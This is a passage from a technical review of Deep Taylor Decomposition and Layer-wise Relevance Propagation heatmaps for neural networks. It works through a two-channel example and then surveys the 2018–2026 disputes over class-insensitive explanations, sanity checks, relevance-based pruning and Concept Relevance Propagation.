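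$$R_i = \sum_j \left.\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\tilde{a}^{(j)}} \left(a_i - \tilde{a}_i^{(j)}\right)$$

Every neuron $j$ has its own root point $\tilde{a}^{(j)}$. Montavon and colleagues motivate repeating the decomposition by the principle of divide and conquer, an argument that *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) calls vague.

They also define what they want from the result, for a function $f$ that is never negative. A heatmap is *conservative* if its values sum to the function's value on every input, and *positive* if none of its values is below zero:

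$$\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x) \qquad\qquad R_p(x) \geq 0$$

A heatmap is *consistent* if it is both conservative and positive. When $f(x) = 0$, a consistent heatmap has to be empty, whereas one that is only conservative could show strong positive and negative patches that cancel. Positivity assumes that no pixel is evidence against the class. If every local expansion is consistent, the final heatmap is too.

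Montavon and colleagues point out that consistency still allows very different explanations. A heatmap that spreads the score evenly over all pixels is consistent, and so is one that gives the entire score to the first pixel.

To expand $R_k$, one needs it as a function of the activations below. Such a function exists, as Samek and colleagues note, because the activations of one layer determine everything above it, including the relevance that later comes back down. But it is about as complicated as the network itself. DTD replaces it with a simple approximation, which Montavon and colleagues write in their 2017 tutorial as

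$$R_k = a_k c_k$$

where $c_k$ is positive and constant. The relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias have all been multiplied by $c_k$, and such a neuron is easy to expand.

For the output neuron the assumption holds exactly, with $c_k = 1$, because its relevance is its own score. One layer down, it has to follow from the rule that carried the relevance there. With z-plus, the relevance of a neuron $j$ is

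$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+} R_k$$

The factor $c_j$ is positive. It depends on $a_j$ only through sums over many neurons, so the tutorial treats it as approximately constant. The same reasoning then applies to every layer below.

The approximation is poor in the two-channel network because it sums over so few terms. At (2, 1), the z-plus rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 8, so its factor is 4. If $x_1$ rises to 3, its relevance becomes 15 and its factor 5. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, each one should affect the factor far less. But moving to a root point usually changes many activations at once, so the factor may change more than the effect of a single input would lead us to expect.

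### Rules from input domains and search directions

Take a neuron $j$ with $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and relevance $R_j = c_j \max(0, z_j)$. If $z_j$ is zero or negative, there is no relevance to pass on. Otherwise, start at the actual activations and move in a straight line until $z_j$ reaches zero. Writing $v$ for the direction of that line, the root is

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i - \frac{z_j}{\sum_h v_h w_{hj}}\, v_i$$

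The slope of $R_j$ with respect to $a_i$ is $c_j w_{ij}$ everywhere on the active side. Multiplying it by $a_i - \tilde{a}_i$ gives the share of input $i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h v_h w_{hj}}\, R_j$$

The Taylor expansion has no higher-order terms because the neuron is linear while it is active. The fractions add up to one for any direction $v$, so relevance is conserved even if the neuron has a bias.

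The search direction has to keep the root among inputs that can occur, so Montavon and colleagues derive a rule for each kind of input. They require biases to be zero or negative, so a neuron is always off when all its inputs are zero.

| Rule | Permitted inputs | Search direction $v_i$ | Share proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w-squared | any real number | $w_{ij}$ | $w_{ij}^2$ |
| z-plus | zero or above | $a_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, otherwise 0 | $a_i w_{ij}^+$ |
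| Bounded input | between $l_i \leq 0$ and $h_i \geq 0$ | $a_i - l_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, $a_i - h_i$ if $w_{ij} < 0$ | $a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$ |

If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root lies along the gradient, so $v_i = w_{ij}$. Substituting this into the formula gives the w-squared rule. The rule divides the relevance $R_j$ into fractions that depend only on the weights, though $R_j$ itself still varies from image to image.

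ReLU activations can't be negative, but the nearest root may have negative coordinates. For channel A, the nearest root from (2, 1) is (0.5, −0.5). When the inputs are ReLU activations, the search instead moves towards the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and the others keep their values. Only negative contributions and a non-positive bias remain there, so the neuron must be off, and the line to that point must cross a root. The z-plus rule follows this line and gives relevance only to the inputs with positive weights, because only they change.

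Pixels range from a lowest value $l_i$ to a highest value $h_i$, which can be negative and positive respectively after the usual preprocessing. The search for a root moves towards the point where inputs with positive weights are at their lowest and inputs with negative weights are at their highest. Every contribution there is zero or negative, so this line also crosses a root. The resulting rule, also written z^B, gives relevance to a dark pixel if the neuron's weight at that position is negative.

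Because all three rules give only non-negative shares, they are consistent for a single layer of ReLU neurons whose activations are summed to form the output, as Montavon and colleagues prove. Searching straight towards the origin, with $v_i = a_i$, stays within all three domains and gives the basic LRP rule. This rule is conservative but not positive, because its shares can be negative.

### Channel B around three root points

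In the two-channel network, channel B has the relevance $R_B = 6 \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which is 6 at the input (2, 1). Its slopes are 6 and −6, so a root $(\tilde{x}_1, \tilde{x}_2)$ gives

$$R_1 = 6(2 - \tilde{x}_1) \qquad\qquad R_2 = -6(1 - \tilde{x}_2)$$

| Root point | Distance from (2, 1) | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 6 | 0 | z-plus |
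| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 3 | 3 | w-squared |
| (0, 0) | 2.24 | 12 | −6 | basic |

All three results sum to 6, but each gives $x_2$ a different role. The root (1, 1) lowers $x_1$ until the channel switches off and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so $x_2$ gets no relevance. The root (1.5, 1.5) changes both inputs, and $x_2$ gets half the relevance because its value was low. With the origin as the reference, $x_2$ gets −6 because its presence reduces the channel's activation.

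Every point $(t, t)$ is a root of B and gives relevances of $12 - 6t$ and $6t - 6$. Any pair of numbers that sums to 6 therefore comes from some root, which later led to the objection that freely chosen root points can justify any explanation. Requiring positivity restricts $t$ to between 1 and 2, but this still allows the root (2, 2), which assigns all the relevance to $x_2$. The input domain narrows the choice further but does not determine it. If both inputs were pixels with values between 0 and 2, the bounded-input rule would use the root (1.33, 1.33) and give 4 and 2, although the z-plus root would also lie within that range.

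### Two relevance models for deep networks

The 2015 paper uses the term "relevance model" for any simplified function that replaces a neuron's true relevance, and it gives two versions. Both have the form of the single-layer network, so the rules above apply to them.

The *min-max model* learns the function from data. To predict the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron, it adds up the outputs of several trained ReLU units:

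$$y_j = \max\left(0, \sum_i a_i u_{ij} + e_j\right), \qquad \hat{R}_k = \sum_j y_j$$

The bias $e_j$ carries information from the layers above, whose relevances are $R_l$:

$$e_j = \min\left(0, \sum_l R_l u_{lj} + d_j\right)$$

Since $e_j$ is never positive, it can only inhibit the unit, keeping it off when the lower layer contains a feature that is not relevant to the higher layers. Training adjusts the parameters $u_{ij}$, $u_{lj}$ and $d_j$ to minimize the squared difference between $\hat{R}_k$ and the true relevance $R_k$. Relevance is conserved only up to the remaining error, and explaining a large network requires training these extra models first.

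The *training-free model* avoids that cost. It covers networks in which a pooling step combines a group of activations $a_j$ into one activation $a_k$, by summing them, taking the largest, or something in between. If z-plus has explained the layer above, the relevance of the pooled neuron factorizes into

$$R_k = \left(\sum_j a_j\right) \cdot r_k \cdot d_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the ratio of the pooled activation to the sum of the group, and $d_k$ depends on the relevance in higher layers. Montavon and colleagues treat both as constants. Without pooling, this is the tutorial's $R_k = a_k c_k$.

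The pooled neuron's relevance is then divided among the neurons in its group in proportion to their activations. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance. This holds even under max-pooling, where the original LRP gave all of it to the neuron with the larger activation. The ratio $r_k$ stays the same if all activations in the group grow by the same factor, but changes if only one of them grows. Under max-pooling, for example, raising the 1 to a 2 lowers the ratio from 0.75 to 0.6. The training-free model requires the z-plus rule in every layer except the first, where the w-squared or bounded-input rule can be used instead.

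### Starting from a hidden channel

The derivation also works when relevance starts at a hidden layer, because each step needs only a neuron whose relevance is roughly its activation times a constant. A hidden channel is a grid of such neurons. To explain one channel's part in a decision, one runs the backward pass down to that channel's layer, sets the relevance of the layer's other channels to zero, and continues with the same expansions. Achtibat and colleagues later built CRP on this restricted backward pass.

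In the two-channel network, separate z-plus passes for A and B add up to the result of the full backward pass, because each neuron distributes its relevance independently of the others in its layer.

One can also ignore the output and start from the channel's activations, which means setting every $c_k$ to 1. The assumption then holds exactly in the first step, but the resulting map, unlike a relevance map, doesn't depend on the class being explained. For a single neuron this changes only the scale, so B gives 1 and 0 instead of 6 and 0. For a channel with many positions, it can also change which part of the image gets the largest share. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 at one position and 1 at another, with $c_k$ equal to 0.5 and 6. A map of its activation puts 80% of the total on the part of the image that feeds into the first position. The relevances are 2 and 6, so a map of its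 relevance puts 75% on the part that feeds into the second.

The factor $c_k$ can also be negative if the layers above used a rule that permits negative relevance. The roots then stay the same, and the shares change sign. Relevance is still conserved, but the map is no longer positive.

### Experiments on digits and ImageNet

The first test used the single-layer network on images of two handwritten digits side by side. One was a digit from 0 to 3, which the network had to detect, and the other was a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had 400 hidden neurons with biases held at or below zero, and training taught it to output 100 if a target digit was present and 0 if not. Montavon and colleagues compared four methods:

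| Method | Appearance of the heatmaps | Conservative? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | patchy, with relevance on the empty border | no |
| Expansion of the whole network near its closest root | selective, but incomplete | no, much of the relevance is lost |
| DTD with w-squared | blurred and slightly misaligned | yes |
| DTD with bounded input | blurred, but complete and well aligned | yes |

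The results in the last column follow from the proofs, so they test the implementation more than the explanations. The difference between the two DTD variants is more informative because it shows that a rule suited to the actual range of pixel values gives a better heatmap.

A second network had two such layers, with groups of four neurons summed in between. Sensitivity analysis and the single expansion now gave noisy, incomplete heatmaps. Both versions of DTD produced heatmaps much like those for the shallow network. The trained min-max model had no visible advantage over the training-free one, and it conserved relevance only approximately.

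Montavon and colleagues applied the training-free version to two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, without altering either. They used the bounded-input rule in the first layer and z-plus everywhere else. Both networks violate the theory's condition on biases, so they treated positive biases as extra neurons that could absorb relevance. The backward pass skipped the normalization layers. They could not compare the results with root-finding for the whole network because it would have taken too much computation.

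The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches, the wheels of a motorbike and both sides of a volcano's outline. In two harder pictures, one of sheep against a background of similar colour and one of a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance went to the background. Montavon and colleagues judged a small number of chosen ImageNet pictures by eye and did not repeat the test of removing the most relevant pixels. The heatmaps look sensible, but that is weaker evidence than a measured drop in the score.

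Their supplement compares DTD with the earlier LRP rules. DTD heatmaps looked similar across networks and datasets without any tuning, while LRP needed different parameters each time. The alpha-beta setting that suited CaffeNet, for example, made heatmaps too sparse on GoogLeNet and produced much negative relevance on the digits. But LRP heatmaps were sharper and put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not yet explain this and left it to future work.

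### Which LRP rules the theory covers

The 2017 tutorial recommends the z-plus rule as the default for hidden layers, the w-squared rule for real-valued inputs and the bounded-input rule for pixels. The theory covers all three rules. The tutorial also advises training networks with zero or negative biases and with sum- or average-pooling, so that they match the theory more closely.

Samek and colleagues extend the list to the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. The epsilon rule expands around a point on the line from the input to the origin that is not quite a root. For channel B with $\varepsilon = 1$, that point is (1, 0.5), and the shares are 6 and −3. They sum to 3 because the epsilon rule absorbs the remaining 3, which is the channel's relevance at the reference point. The gamma rule expands around a root, which for $\gamma = 1$ is (0.67, 0.67) and gives shares of 8 and −2. As $\gamma$ grows,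 the root moves towards (1, 1), the root of z-plus. Samek and colleagues attribute the steadier heatmaps of the epsilon and gamma rules to reference points that are closer to the input than the origin is.

They list two rules that deep Taylor decomposition does not fully cover. The flat rule, which is not covered at all, divides a neuron's relevance evenly among its inputs and is useful mainly for lowering a heatmap's resolution. The alpha-beta rule is covered only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which makes it identical to z-plus, so the popular setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ has no deep Taylor derivation.

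## Disputes over whether relevance follows the model, 2018 to 2026

A network computes its scores for "zebra" and "elephant" with different weights, so the heatmaps explaining the two scores should differ, even for the same photograph. From 2018, researchers outside the group that developed LRP reported that the z-plus rule often gives nearly the same heatmap for both. The problem also applies to channels, because their relevance comes from the same backward pass.

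### One heatmap for every class

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied LRP to AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. Following deep Taylor decomposition, they used the bounded-input rule in the first layer and z-plus above it. For each ImageNet photograph they made four heatmaps, one for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. All four looked almost identical. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for both classes highlighted both animals.

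Gu and colleagues attributed this to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers. An inactive neuron gets no relevance whichever class is being explained, and each pooling window always passes its relevance to its largest input, so the same pixels receive relevance for every class. This can't be the whole explanation, because the basic rule sends relevance through the same ReLUs and pooling windows, yet its maps changed with the class in later measurements.

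Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a second heatmap from the first:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

$R$ is the ordinary heatmap for "zebra". $R_{\text{dual}}$ represents "not zebra" and starts from the same score, either spread evenly over all the other classes or passed through the last layer's weights with their signs reversed. If both maps conserve that score, their difference sums to zero before the negative values are removed. The result therefore shows where "zebra" receives more relevance than the alternative, and no longer divides up the zebra score.

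The contrastive maps separated the animals in photographs that showed several. Gu and colleagues also ran a larger test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They covered a 9 × 9 pixel patch around each heatmap's highest value and recorded how far the activation of the correct class fell.

| Method | Drop on AlexNet | Drop on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
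| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

LRP did slightly worse than the plain gradient on both networks, and the contrastive versions improved on LRP. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU, did best on VGG-16, and its maps hardly depend on the class either. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method can do well on this test by finding that object without distinguishing between classes.

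The subtraction can also introduce errors. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) constructs a small network in which the penalties from two other classes cancel the relevance of the hidden neuron that matters, and the remaining relevance goes to the wrong input.

### Why positive shares converge

A more general explanation came from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*. They wrote the backward pass as a product of matrices. For each layer $l$, column $j$ of the matrix $Z_l^+$ lists the shares that neuron $j$ gives to the neurons below it. Under z-plus, no share is negative and every column sums to one. The relevance of the inputs is then

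$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n$$

The chosen class enters only through $r_n$, at the far end of the product. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and that the first neuron always divides its relevance 0.7 to 0.3 and the second 0.4 to 0.6. Two explanations that start from different neurons soon become hard to tell apart:

| Layers passed | Starting from neuron 1 | Starting from neuron 2 | Difference |
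|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after ten layers it is about 0.000006. The reason is that each layer mixes the two columns with positive weights, and a mixture of two columns lies between them. With more neurons, the columns span a cone that narrows with every layer. In the limit they all point in one direction $c$, and the product has the form $C = c\,\gamma^T$, a matrix of rank one. For any starting vector $v$,

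$$C v = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

where $\gamma^T v$ is a single number. The class then affects only the scale of the heatmap, which disappears when the map is normalized for display. The matrices still depend on the activations, so different photographs give different maps. That is probably why the maps look sensible when one checks a single class per picture.

Sixt and colleagues proved convergence for infinitely long products, provided that the individual matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16, the product's columns became indistinguishable at a computer's precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow convergence because each neuron passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood.

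Negative shares can prevent convergence. If one of the two neurons split its relevance 1.5 to −0.5 and the other split its relevance −0.2 to 1.2, each layer would multiply the difference by 1.7. The basic rule allows negative shares, which also contribute to its noisy heatmaps.

Sixt and colleagues tested several backpropagation methods on 200 images per network, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network. They first compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converge, including z-plus, scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

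They also ran the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The z-plus maps stayed nearly the same even after some of the convolutional layers had been randomized.

For the third measurement, Sixt and colleagues left the network intact and replaced the relevance in a high layer with two random vectors. They passed both down and computed the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the vectors have the same direction. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that explains the difference from a reference input. The popular alpha-beta setting of 2 and 1 converged too, despite its negative shares. Even in the six-layer network, the median for z-plus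 exceeded 0.999999. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it also converged when they removed this feature.

### Different rules at different depths

Users of LRP had already begun to mix rules. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, a team that includes several of LRP's inventors, agreed that the alpha-beta rule distinguishes poorly between classes when applied to a whole network. They evaluated a composite of three kinds of rule:

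| Part of the network | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | basic, or epsilon with a small constant |
| Convolutional layers | alpha-beta, with α = 1 (z-plus) or α = 2 |
| Layers nearest the pixels | flat or bounded input |

The convergence argument suggests why this should help. Much of the separation between classes happens in the layers near the output, where the composite allows negative shares. In lower layers, where the basic rule would add noise, the composite relies mainly on positive shares.

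To measure the benefit, Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed how much of a heatmap's positive relevance falls inside the box that annotators had drawn around an object. They also weighted this fraction by the size of the box:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

If a box covers 20% of the image and contains 60% of the relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 3. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly has a $\mu_w$ of 1. The experiments used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC. Many Pascal photographs show several classes, so there were about 15,000 image-class pairs.

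The composite was better at locating objects and distinguishing between classes than a single rule used throughout the network. On a photograph of a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the uniform maps highlighted the same areas for both classes, while the composite maps separated the animals. Judging maps by how well they locate objects assumes that the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this assumption by covering either the object or the rest of the picture. The correct class's score fell further when they covered the object.

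A heatmap can highlight the right object without reflecting the answer it is meant to explain. Arras and colleagues had found that z-plus highlighted the right objects in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, and they suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. In the 1,000 heatmaps they compared, changing the question made a visible difference, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one made almost none. This network combines the question with the image features before its last layers, so the question affects the activations that z-plus uses. The heatmap could therefore change with the question even if it didn't reflect the layers that choose the answer.

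Sixt and colleagues also tested the composite and found that it only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, the maps did change when they randomized the weights, but convergence began again in the convolutional layers. The upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map without changing the details within them. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, for example, the class can rescale the map only on an 8 × 8 grid. On ResNet-50, the composite still converged across the whole image, because the last layers have only 7 × 7 positions, which a few 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to mix.

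### What the randomization test rewards

LRP's developers also questioned the randomization test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomization test with a removal test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with a blurred copy. On the removal test, several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, but the randomization test reversed this ranking.

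One reason is that the test favors noisy heatmaps. It counts a low SSIM between the heatmaps before and after randomization as a success, and two unrelated random patterns have an SSIM near zero, so a heatmap of pure noise would score very well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage that has little to do with how well they explain the model.

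Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output, whatever the weights in the upper layers are. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues considered two groups of activations feeding a neuron with random weights, with the activations in one group at least $K$ times as large as those in the other. If both groups have the same number of activations and $K = 10$, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more. In networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections also carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a good heatmap should also have stayed similar.

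These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test, and they cast doubt on the scores of 0.4 to 0.8 for the methods that don't converge, since some of that dissimilarity may be noise. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, judging by eye, found the basic rule's heatmaps hardly specific to a class. But the evidence against z-plus still holds, because neither comparing the heatmaps for two classes nor passing two random relevance vectors through a trained network involves random weights. Binder and colleagues themselves accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap responds to the weights.

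### Root points outside the linear region

Sixt and Landgraf mainly criticized the theory behind the rules. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. A first-order Taylor expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region. Deep Taylor decomposition is therefore restricted in the same way as a single expansion, to regions that can be tiny in a deep network.

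They then ask what happens if the reference points stay fixed while the input moves slightly. In simplified form, write the relevance of neuron $j$ as $R_j = g_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)$, where $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to $a_j$. Expanding $R_j$ over the layer below requires its own slope:

$$\frac{dR_j}{da_j} = g_j \left(1 - \frac{d\tilde{a}_j}{da_j}\right)$$

If $\tilde{a}_j$ is constant, the slope is $g_j$. The chain rule then combines these slopes into the ordinary gradient of the network, and each pixel's relevance is its gradient times its difference from the reference image. With an all-zero (black) reference image, this is gradient times input, the method whose noise deep Taylor decomposition was meant to avoid.

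If the reference point moves with the input, the second term can take any value. Channel B of the two-channel network has an activation of 1, a slope of 6 and, with a reference activation of 0, a relevance of 6. If this reference rises by 0.5 whenever B's activation rises by 1, B's relevance is still 6, but its slope falls to 3, so the inputs receive half as much relevance. If the reference rises by 2 instead, the slope is −6 and every relevance value below B changes sign. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

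Conservation would exclude these particular choices, because they would leave part of B's relevance at the reference point. But conservation still allows any split between $x_1$ and $x_2$, as the earlier root points for B show. The objection therefore holds in a weaker form, and something other than the Taylor expansion has to select the rule.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the root points lie. They built an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. If a root is in the same region as the input, the gradients at the two points must be equal. None of the rules they tested always met this condition. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the root points met it, and 13.85% gave the same network output as the original input, so they could not account for that output. This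 one small network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it does not show how large the errors are in a trained classifier, although deeper networks have more and smaller regions.

### Proposals and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, object that mixed rules leave the user with several parameters to set for each dataset. Their alternative has none. It drops the division by $z_j$ that makes the basic rule unstable and divides by the number of inputs $M_j$ instead:

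$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{M_j}\, a_i w_{ij}\, R_j$$

They state that this conserves relevance up to a constant factor, but in the two-channel network the factor differs between the channels. At the input (2, 1), A and B receive 13.5 and 27, still a ratio of one to two, but A passes on 20.25 and B only 13.5. Multiplying B's weights by 10, as in the earlier example, raises what B passes on from 13.5 to 135. The rule avoids extreme values but, unlike the basic rule and z-plus, makes the heatmap depend on the scale of each channel's activations.

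*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the existing maps represent the input information used in the decision rather than score the inputs. This would fit the observation that the maps outline objects well but barely change with the class. It would also mean that bright pixels are not necessarily evidence for the class.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, lists failed sanity checks as a common result of modifying the backpropagation rules, with guided backpropagation as its example. It traces many of these failures to choices that papers leave unstated. For LRP, the rule used in each layer is one of those choices.

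### Pruning by relevance

Heatmap tests evaluate the relevance scores of pixels. Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, can test the scores of hidden channels directly. If relevance measures what a channel contributes, removing the least relevant channels should barely affect the network's performance.

*Pruning by Explaining* (2019) describes a pruning procedure that computes each filter's relevance with LRP, removes the least relevant filters, retrains the network briefly if necessary, and repeats. The argument for using relevance rather than other criteria is that it is directly linked to the output.

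In the two-channel network, pruning by activation would remove B and reduce the output from 9 to 3, while pruning by relevance would remove A and reduce it to 6. Rescaling B's weights as before can reverse a ranking by activation, weight or gradient, but does not affect a ranking by relevance.

But activation times gradient has the same advantage, since it equals the basic rule's relevance in a ReLU network without biases. If LRP prunes better than that simpler criterion, the improvement must come from the modified rules. Those rules can also cause mistakes. Under z-plus, a channel that only lowers the output gets no relevance, so pruning would remove it first, even if it keeps the network from predicting a wrong class.

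According to the short survey in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026), early studies found that networks lost little performance when low-relevance parameters were removed. Later work used relevance to choose which parts of a network to store with fewer bits, which could preserve accuracy better than choosing by weight size. These results support relevance as a rough measure of a channel's importance over many images. They are weaker evidence about any single image, and retraining can hide errors because the remaining channels adapt. Pruning also does not test whether a channel's heatmap shows the feature the channel detects.

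### A heatmap that starts from one channel

Convergence can affect both stages of computing a channel's heatmap, the pass from the output to the channel and the pass from the channel to the pixels.

In the first stage, it affects which channels appear relevant. If z-plus has converged by the time it reaches a layer, the channels of that layer get almost the same shares of relevance for "zebra" as for "elephant". A ranking of channels by relevance would then depend little on the class. The composite reduces this problem by using the basic or epsilon rule near the output, at least in networks like VGG-16 that end in several fully connected layers.

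In the second stage, heatmaps for different channels can look alike. Gu and colleagues observed this in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. They started LRP from each of eight neurons that were active on a photograph the network classified as a toyshop, and the eight heatmaps were almost identical. Contrastive LRP, with reversed weights, highlighted a lion for one neuron, a gorilla for another, and a panda or a tiger for others. When Gu and colleagues covered the patch that the contrastive map highlighted for a neuron, that neuron's activation dropped sharply, so the neurons did respond to different parts of the picture even though the ordinary heatmaps did not show it.

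Those neurons are an unfavourable case, since each one receives input from the whole image and has 13 convolutional layers below it. A neuron in a convolutional channel receives input from a smaller area, and relevance that starts there can reach only that area. Two channels should therefore still produce different heatmaps if they are relevant at different positions. They are harder to separate when they are relevant at the same position, especially late in the network, where the rules have more layers below the channel in which to converge. The composite does not solve this, because it still uses mostly positive shares in those layers.

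A heatmap for a late channel is thus better evidence of where in the picture the channel responded than of which colour, texture or shape it responded to. A second heatmap, started from another channel at the same position, can test this. If the two look the same, the details within the highlighted area come from the layers below and cannot be attributed to the channel.

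## Concept Relevance Propagation and maps for single channels, 2022 to 2023

An ordinary heatmap adds up the relevance that each pixel receives from all channels. In the two-channel network, for example, it shows that $x_1$ has a relevance of 8 under z-plus, but not that 2 came from A and 6 from B. A real network has hundreds of channels in each of many layers, so the heatmap shows which pixels mattered without identifying the features the network detected there.

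Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast, and a ResNet-34 they trained to distinguish bird species. The ordinary heatmap is strongest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the stripe's colour, its shape, or both mattered. Heatmaps for other species also highlighted the head or upper body, so they explain little about how the network tells the species apart.

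The brightest part of a heatmap may not belong to the most important feature. On a photograph of a dog, fur contributed more to the "dog" score than the eyes did, but the eye stood out on the map because brightness depends on relevance per pixel. Suppose fur receives relevance of 30 spread over 3,000 pixels, and an eye receives 10 over 100 pixels. Each eye pixel is then ten times as bright as a fur pixel, even though the fur contributes three times as much in total.

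### A mask over channels

LRP already applies a mask at the output, where only the chosen class keeps its score. CRP does the same in hidden layers. The user specifies a set of conditions $\theta$, which lists the outputs and channels that may pass on relevance. If $\theta_l$ is the list for layer $l$, the basic rule becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc}\, R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

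Here $R_j(x \mid \theta)$ is the relevance that neuron $j$ receives under the conditions in higher layers. $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum equals either $R_j$ or zero. A condition on a convolutional channel keeps the relevance of its neurons at all positions. A layer without conditions passes on all relevance. The mask also works with the other LRP rules, which only change the fraction in front of the sum.

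To explain one picture, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run LRP as usual from the score of the chosen class down to the layer of interest.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions, and choose channels by hand or from the top of this ranking.
3. For one chosen channel, set the relevance of every other channel in the layer to zero.
4. Pass the remaining relevance down to the pixels and colour them by their scores.
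5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other chosen channels.

Achtibat and colleagues used the composite of epsilon, z-plus and flat rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues had evaluated. A separate implementation, Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation*, applies the same composite to a small digit classifier. The user picks a layer, then either lists channels or requests the $n$ most relevant ones, and gets one heatmap per channel.

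For the two-channel network at the input (2, 1), the z-plus rule gives these maps:

| Channels that pass on relevance | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The last row is the ordinary heatmap, which is the sum of the other two rows. It doesn't show that all of the relevance of $x_2$ comes from A.

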